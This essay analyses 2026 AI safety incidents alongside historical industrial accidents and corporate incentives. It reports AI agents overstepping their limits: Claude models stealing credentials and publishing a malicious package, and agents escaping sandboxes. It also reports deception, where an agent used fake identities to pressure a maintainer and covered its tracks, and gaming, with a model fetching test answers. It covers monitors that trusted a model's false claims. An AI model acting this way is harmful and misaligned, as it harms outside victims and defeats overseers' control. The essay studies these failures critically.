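Two ordinary precautions would probably have saved Herzberg. One was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had a reason not to run both systems at once, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. But Uber made Volvo's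 braking available after the crash, so these problems could be solved.

The other precaution was a second person in the car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one operator per car less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two. Under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff could use Cruise's practice as evidence that Uber's was too lax. Uber also had no safety division and could not document how often managers checked videos of its operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

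The Tempe crash illustrates the ordinary-firm view well. The software was experimental and failed in a surprising way, but a simple backup would still have worked because the emergency brakes did not depend on that software. An important difference is that an AI agent can look for a way around its backup.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise changed the software and told the federal road safety regulator that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. The company could have made this change earlier, though the sequence of events was unusual and it is not clear that anyone had foreseen it.

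Cruise did itself more damage by the way it reported the crash. The next day it showed regulators a video without pointing out the dragging, and it left the dragging out of early written reports. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Its conduct is a reason to be cautious about the companies' own accounts of the 2026 incidents.

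The Tesla case involved a product already on sale. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and held it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

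The hazard was well known. After an earlier death, the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on other roads. The parties disagreed about whether a restriction would have saved Benavides. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, and Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. Either way, the case does little to support the special-danger view, because the main hazard was an inattentive driver who trusted the system too much.

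### Flattery, Hitler and undressed photographs

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Some of its expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's manner was slightly off, but the results of standard tests and a trial with a small group of users were good. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although researchers had been publishing on it for years. It began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. A specific test would probably have caught such an abrupt change, but it would not have removed the tendency, which milder versions of the model shared.

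Elon Musk's company xAI had clearer warnings about Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and promised to review such changes more strictly. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that for 16 hours outdated code had given Grok instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. The company presumably did not expect this result, but testing the instructions on a few hundred hostile posts would very likely have revealed it.

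Around the start of 2026, Grok let users edit photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok was following users' instructions, and other large companies' image tools already refused most requests of this kind. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries intervened. Of the cases in the table, this one best fits the phrase "cut corners".

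### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

The cases where the two views lead to different conclusions are from 2026. In one, the company at first held a position close to the ordinary-firm view, then moved away from it.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of 141,006 test runs its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests models for several laboratories. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the environment was open to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

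In four runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took credentials from it. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried to find money for one before it discovered an email provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour before PyPI removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

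Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would make it similar to the Tempe case. Its prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic said it might have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand, watch the logs live, and tell the models which systems were off limits.

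After a longer investigation, Anthropic revised its diagnosis and wrote in a later assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

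Anthropic was cautiously optimistic in July partly because the research model had stopped its attack on its own. That also looks less reassuring now, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it.

Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The drop suggests better training helps. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause, its pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and it does not know how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

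Even so, Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is the standard precaution. Its new live monitors also reliably catch the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would not have been an adequate substitute for isolation. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

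The later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

### One contractor and several laboratories

Models from two other Irregular customers, Meta and OpenAI, also reached the internet during the firm's tests and compromised outside organisations, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, and Google's Gemini was involved in a separate case.

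Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test scenario. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real but little-known domain, and the models had internet access. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked the real site, which lacked several common protections. Irregular therefore argues that its customers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". One critic told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

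The critic is right about how to count victims, or models that attacked a real company, and Irregular has a point about how to count independent failures of containment. But Irregular's explanation covers only part of what Anthropic reported, because the PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets came from two other scenarios.

The mistake had mundane causes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access. In such arrangements, each side can easily assume that the other is checking. Irregular usually had two or three days for a round of at least thousands of simulations. The intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot in logs already full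 of permitted hacking. Blocking all but a list of approved addresses is much easier because it does not depend on anyone noticing an intrusion.

Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may no longer hold as models get stronger. It therefore agrees with the ordinary-firm view about what caused most of these incidents in 2026, but doesn't assume that future incidents will have the same cause.

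Not every laboratory's problem came from Irregular. ComplexDiscovery describes a case at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose model Kimi K3 fetched test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub because the list of permitted sites was too broad. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also visited the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to OpenAI, the agents read public information and compromised nothing. The Australian case appears more serious because the agents got into a government system, the Medicare portal. Reading a public web page is hardly comparable to stealing credentials, so counts of "rogue AI" incidents should separate the two. But in both countries, OpenAI's agents went where the company had not expected them to go.

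### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates frontier models. It sells no products and has no competitors. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

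Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In the worst sequence, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and Scientific American reports that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

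AISI was careless in a familiar way. It used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations but not in these, and nobody watched the runs live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Traffic passing through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, eventually set off a general security alarm, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

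The agents' conduct is harder to attribute to carelessness. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deception in models whose makers had trained them to behave well. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

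Cutting off the internet would have protected the maintainer but made the test less useful, because AISI wants to know what a criminal with a capable model could do, and criminals have internet access. AISI is now building finer controls and live monitoring. A closed network would have taken little away from OpenAI's and Irregular's tests, since their models were not supposed to be online anyway.

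AISI's agents attacked outsiders in about one run in 12, and Anthropic's in about one in 23,500. The models, tasks and definitions all differed, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. In AISI's tests, attacks occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

### A careless industry or an unsolved problem?

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two reports in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. More reports have followed, but not all of them are independent, because the cases at Anthropic and Meta and one of OpenAI's all came from Irregular's environments. OpenAI's package server, Moonshot's list of permitted sites and AISI's decision to allow internet access were separate failures.

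The shared contractor explains why several laboratories failed at the same time, but not why their models attacked real companies when they could. If the models had reliably stopped at the first sign of a real target, the open connection would have been an embarrassing but harmless mistake.

Carelessness explains more about these incidents than any unique danger in the models does. In nearly all of them, somebody left out a check that a security specialist would recognise, and usually nobody was watching the agents live. AISI says its settings were common practice in the field, but common practice can still be unsafe. The models also behaved similarly across organisations, even though Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately and AISI is not part of their commercial race. In all three organisations' tests, models entered outsiders' systems while pursuing an assigned task, sometimes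 after writing that this might be wrong.

So the containment failures look like carelessness, but nobody seems to have solved the problem of the models' readiness to exploit them. The best evidence that this problem remains unsolved is the roughly 30% rate for Anthropic's newer models, because Anthropic knew about the fault and had strong reasons to fix it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions further cases that came to light in October, in which Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and one sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia. These cases would support the special-danger view only if they happened despite the new controls.

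### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, may be able to use its legal powers to answer the four questions better. It confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating several AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

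The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. A central question is whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour. Outsiders mostly have to guess who knew of the hazards and when, but internal records should show this.

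The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This resembles the Hand test, but the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. The FTC has used this rule for years against companies that protected customers' data poorly. A company that has been hacked is less obviously a consumer, so it may be easier to prove that a safety claim was misleading than that a practice was unfair.

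In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. To win an order against an AI developer that survives appeal, the FTC would therefore have to describe adequate containment in some detail. That is possible if the precautions are standard, but much harder if nobody knows which precautions will contain the next model.

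At an event in September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI and said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in hacking tests cause harm. That conclusion is reasonable, but his comparison assumes the tool was told to do what it did, and nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face or a volunteer on GitHub. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violations when Keith wrote in October.

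### What the incident databases count

Three public collections are meant to record AI incidents more systematically. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, gathers news reports that people submit and groups them into incidents of harm or near harm. It holds well over a thousand incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds events in the world's news and has recorded thousands.

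None of these totals measures how dangerous AI is. The number of incidents can rise because more people use AI, because journalists take more interest or because companies search their records. The totals also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without trouble. The AI Incident Database overrepresents English-language news and usually misses harm that never reaches the news. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had breached, the two it reached had not noticed, so without Anthropic's search those intrusions would probably not be in any database.

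The same events can also appear twice. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (10 August 2026) covers Irregular's tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (1 September 2026) covers the intrusions by Anthropic's models again. Both entries contain AI-generated summaries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views.

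The August entry attributes the breaches to the use of the models during testing, while the September entry attributes them to a malfunction caused by badly configured environments. Neither summary includes Anthropic's later diagnosis of recklessness and biased reasoning. Classifications based on early news reports will tend to repeat a company's first explanation.

MIT's scheme classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after the system's release. These categories are useful for sorting incidents but fit Mythos 5 poorly, because it published its package deliberately while claiming that the registry was simulated. They also do not record whether the developer skipped a standard precaution or whether the precaution would have worked, so researchers cannot settle the dispute between the two views by counting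 entries.

### What four years without a catastrophe can show

Chatbots have been in mass use for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe in that time. This is weak evidence that the special-danger view is exaggerated, because four years can easily pass without a rare event.

If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the probability of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out any value of *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53, so four such years rule out only yearly chances above about 53%.

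A much smaller yearly chance would still be alarming. Four clear years would happen 66% of the time if the yearly chance were 10%, and 96% of the time if it were 1%. The record is only about one and a half times as likely at 1% as at 10%, so it should do little to sway anyone undecided between them. It would take 29 clear years to rule out a yearly chance above 10%, and about 300 to rule out one above 1%.

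Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows the same limit with more data. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If we treat the trips as independent and equally risky, 50,000 trips without a death rule out only a risk above about 1 in 17,000 per trip. If the risk had been close to that level, a company with this record should still have expected a death within the next 17,000 trips.

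The assumption of a constant chance is also too generous, because the chatbots of 2023 could do little except write, while the agents of 2026 run for days and break into servers. If only the last year is relevant to today's agents, a single clear year rules out only chances above 95%. This doesn't show that the risk is high, since the same record also fits a chance of one in a million.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power study near misses to estimate how often something starts to go wrong and how likely the remaining barriers are to fail. If ten serious containment failures happen every year, the yearly risk of catastrophe is almost 10% when each has a 1% chance of turning into one, and about 0.1% when each has a 0.01% chance. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how often such failures happen, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely one is to turn into a catastrophe.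 In the British case, the last barrier was a volunteer who read the code before approving it.

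## Why firms cut corners on safety

Many of the precautions missing in the incidents of 2026 were cheap compared with the harm they could have prevented. Companies leave out such precautions partly because of how they weigh costs and partly out of habit. This can happen without anyone wishing harm or deciding that safety doesn't matter.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a developer could spend six weeks strengthening its containment before it trains a new model. The delay would cost it $100 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. That would reduce expected damage by $200 million, so the delay is worth it for society.

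But the developer won't pay for all of the damage. Some victims never learn who harmed them, others can't sue for the kind of loss they suffered, and a large enough loss would exceed the company's assets. If the developer expects to bear a quarter of the damage, the delay saves it only $50 million, and a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will skip the delay. Economists call the other three quarters an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders.

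Rivals make waiting more expensive. Much of the $100 million cost comes from losing customers to a competitor whose model came out first. If every developer waited six weeks, none would lose customers this way, and the delay might cost each of them only $40 million. Each would then find the delay worthwhile, but none will wait alone. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a rule that makes every developer take the precaution, even while it skips the precaution.

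It is also hard to get credit for a precaution. If a firm delays a product to make it safer and no accident follows, there probably wouldn't have been one without the delay either. The engineer who insisted on the delay can be blamed for the lost sales but can't show that it prevented a disaster.

Suppose the company skips the delay several times and nothing goes wrong. Its staff come to believe that waiting lowers the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, though the real risk hasn't changed. On that estimate, skipping the delay saves the company $12.5 million, and it would refuse to wait even if all its rivals agreed to.

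### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for no damage. They investigated, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and accepted damage of that size. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted that too.

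The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised against flying because cold stiffens the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. Their data were incomplete, and the managers they had to convince were used to shuttles returning safely with damaged rings. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

Vaughan found that people mostly followed the rules, including the formal risk reviews, but had gradually changed what they considered acceptable. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. A company whose standards shift in this way may have internal records full of careful reasoning, but a court can still find that its standards were too low.

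AI testing shows signs of the same drift. In June, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after seeing its agents attack the surrounding equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access partly because that had seemed acceptable with earlier models. The institute has no shareholders or competitors, so commercial pressure can't be the whole cause, and making accidents more expensive for companies may not stop the drift.

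A clean record is even less reassuring in AI than it was at NASA, because the models keep changing while the shuttle's joints stayed much the same. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test system after a researcher dared it to get out and send a message. It then found a way to reach the wider internet. Anthropic did not treat this as normal, but it did not search the records of its hacking tests for real intrusions until July.

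### Boeing: a deadline and a sales promise

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and a US House committee published its findings on the crashes in September 2020. Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 under pressure from Airbus, whose more fuel-efficient A320neo was selling very well. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane carried two. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

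Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots did. Regulators could have required the training if Boeing had drawn attention to MCAS, and Boeing got the regulator to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld a test result. The company assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

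In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the regulator, and the grounding of the MAX cost it roughly $20 billion. A second sensor and simulator sessions would have cost far less. Boeing underestimated a loss it would bear itself, so externalities can't fully explain its decision to go without them. The mistake is easier to understand if its staff had stopped seeing the danger.

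Boeing's regulator did little better. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

### The Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In the usual story, Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The figures come from a real Ford memo from 1973.

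| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story of the Pinto memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for the federal road safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Its figures covered cars and light trucks across the American industry. The figure of $200,000 per death was the regulator's estimate of the cost to society, not the damages Ford expected to pay. The Pinto had been on sale since 1970, before Ford wrote the memo, so the memo could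 not have guided its design.

The memo is therefore a poor example of a company ignoring other people's losses, because Ford's analysts counted all of them. Their method is close to the Hand test. The dollar value they put on a life is open to objection, and the change would have passed their test if they had used about $690,000.

Schwartz still thought part of the case against Ford was fair, because the company had left out affordable improvements to the tank. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. There was evidence that improvements costing about $15 per car would have protected the tank in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 mph. Ford had wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and engineers working under such limits give up safety a little at a time. A careless AI company may likewise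 have no memo in its files that trades lives against money for investigators to find.

Like Boeing, AI developers face pressure from rivals' products and are tempted to tell outsiders too little. But they face weaker checks. An air crash is impossible to hide, and a regulator can ground the planes. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical incidents to the state. KQED reports that this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the type of test OpenAI was running in July. A developer that can keep an accident quiet bears even fewer of its consequences.

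Boeing and Ford could also have fixed the specific defects in their products with known methods. AI developers know how to close an open network connection, but they don't know how to make a model reliably avoid using one.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share sale that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Neither Boeing nor Ford warned shareholders of such risks from its products. Anthropic also claimed to take a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

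The prospectus is nevertheless good evidence of ordinary incentives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the consequences Anthropic listed include regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business".

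Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic wrote about risks to investors because a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares. Still, the filing's wording illustrates how a company's accounts include harm to strangers only to the extent that regulators, courts or customers make the company pay for it.

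Anthropic said a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. A careless company's rivals would therefore bear part of the loss, which further weakens that company's reason to be careful. The shared risk also gives more careful companies a selfish reason to want rules for the others. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that investors were being asked to fund a race even though "capability could outpace safety".

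### Promises weakened and kept

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition closely matches the commercial incentive, because a company with a big lead loses few customers by pausing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, KQED reported in July. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it is hardly neutral, but anyone can check the changes in the companies' published policies.

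Companies have kept some other promises. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, about three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and the project did not require it to hold back a product. A promise to pause is harder to keep because doing so may cost a great deal.

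Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi praises the promise in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but writes that neither company is giving full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Even limited access has been useful. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

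Staff testimony supports both views of AI companies. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models get good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. OpenAI looks careless because someone there had anticipated this type of failure. But Herbert-Voss also called it "a really difficult problem to defend against", so ordinary care might not solve it.

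At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described concerns about Sam Altman's truthfulness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding about those concerns. The concerns are a reason to want outside checks on OpenAI's safety claims, but they don't show that the company skipped any particular precaution.

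### The pauses at OpenAI

Developers sometimes stop voluntarily despite competition, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before resuming on 1 October, it blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

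At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Shelving the release is stronger evidence of restraint than a short break in training, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell.

These decisions were real, but ordinary firms make similar ones after an accident. Uber kept its self-driving test cars off public roads for about nine months after the crash in Tempe. In July 2026 the food company Taylor Farms said it was withdrawing its lettuce indefinitely while federal regulators investigated an outbreak of illness. The regulators had linked the outbreak to the lettuce but had not confirmed the source. OpenAI's September pause was short by comparison, and it came after the Hugging Face incident, while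 public inquiries were under way.

It is also uncertain how much the pauses hurt firms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause hurt the company competitively. Perhaps it did, though OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that month that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because Astra was so heavily used. Computers that are not training a model can serve paying customers, so a pause may do less harm when computing power is short.

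### Anthropic's delay

Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to make its models harder to steal and improve their alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

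Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in training its latest model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

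Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, makes the sceptical case about Anthropic's delayed training run. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, apparently the same delay, and it released new versions of its best models ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that the delay probably happened, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

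Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the six-week delay. But investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

Amodei admits that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he describes a counteracting "Race to the Top" in which caution can benefit a company. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for things that recruits and customers can see, such as a published policy or a delayed release. They can't see whether anyone is monitoring an internal test, and that was the type of precaution missing in July.

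The best evidence of restraint is from before the summer's accidents. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his estimate is right, Anthropic gave up much of its lead without the pressure of a public scandal. It began holding Mythos back in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause, so it was still willing to wait when it thought that was right, but no longer wanted to promise to do so.

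### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui, who doubted that they would agree. Amodei wants a law requiring developers that train a significantly more powerful model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

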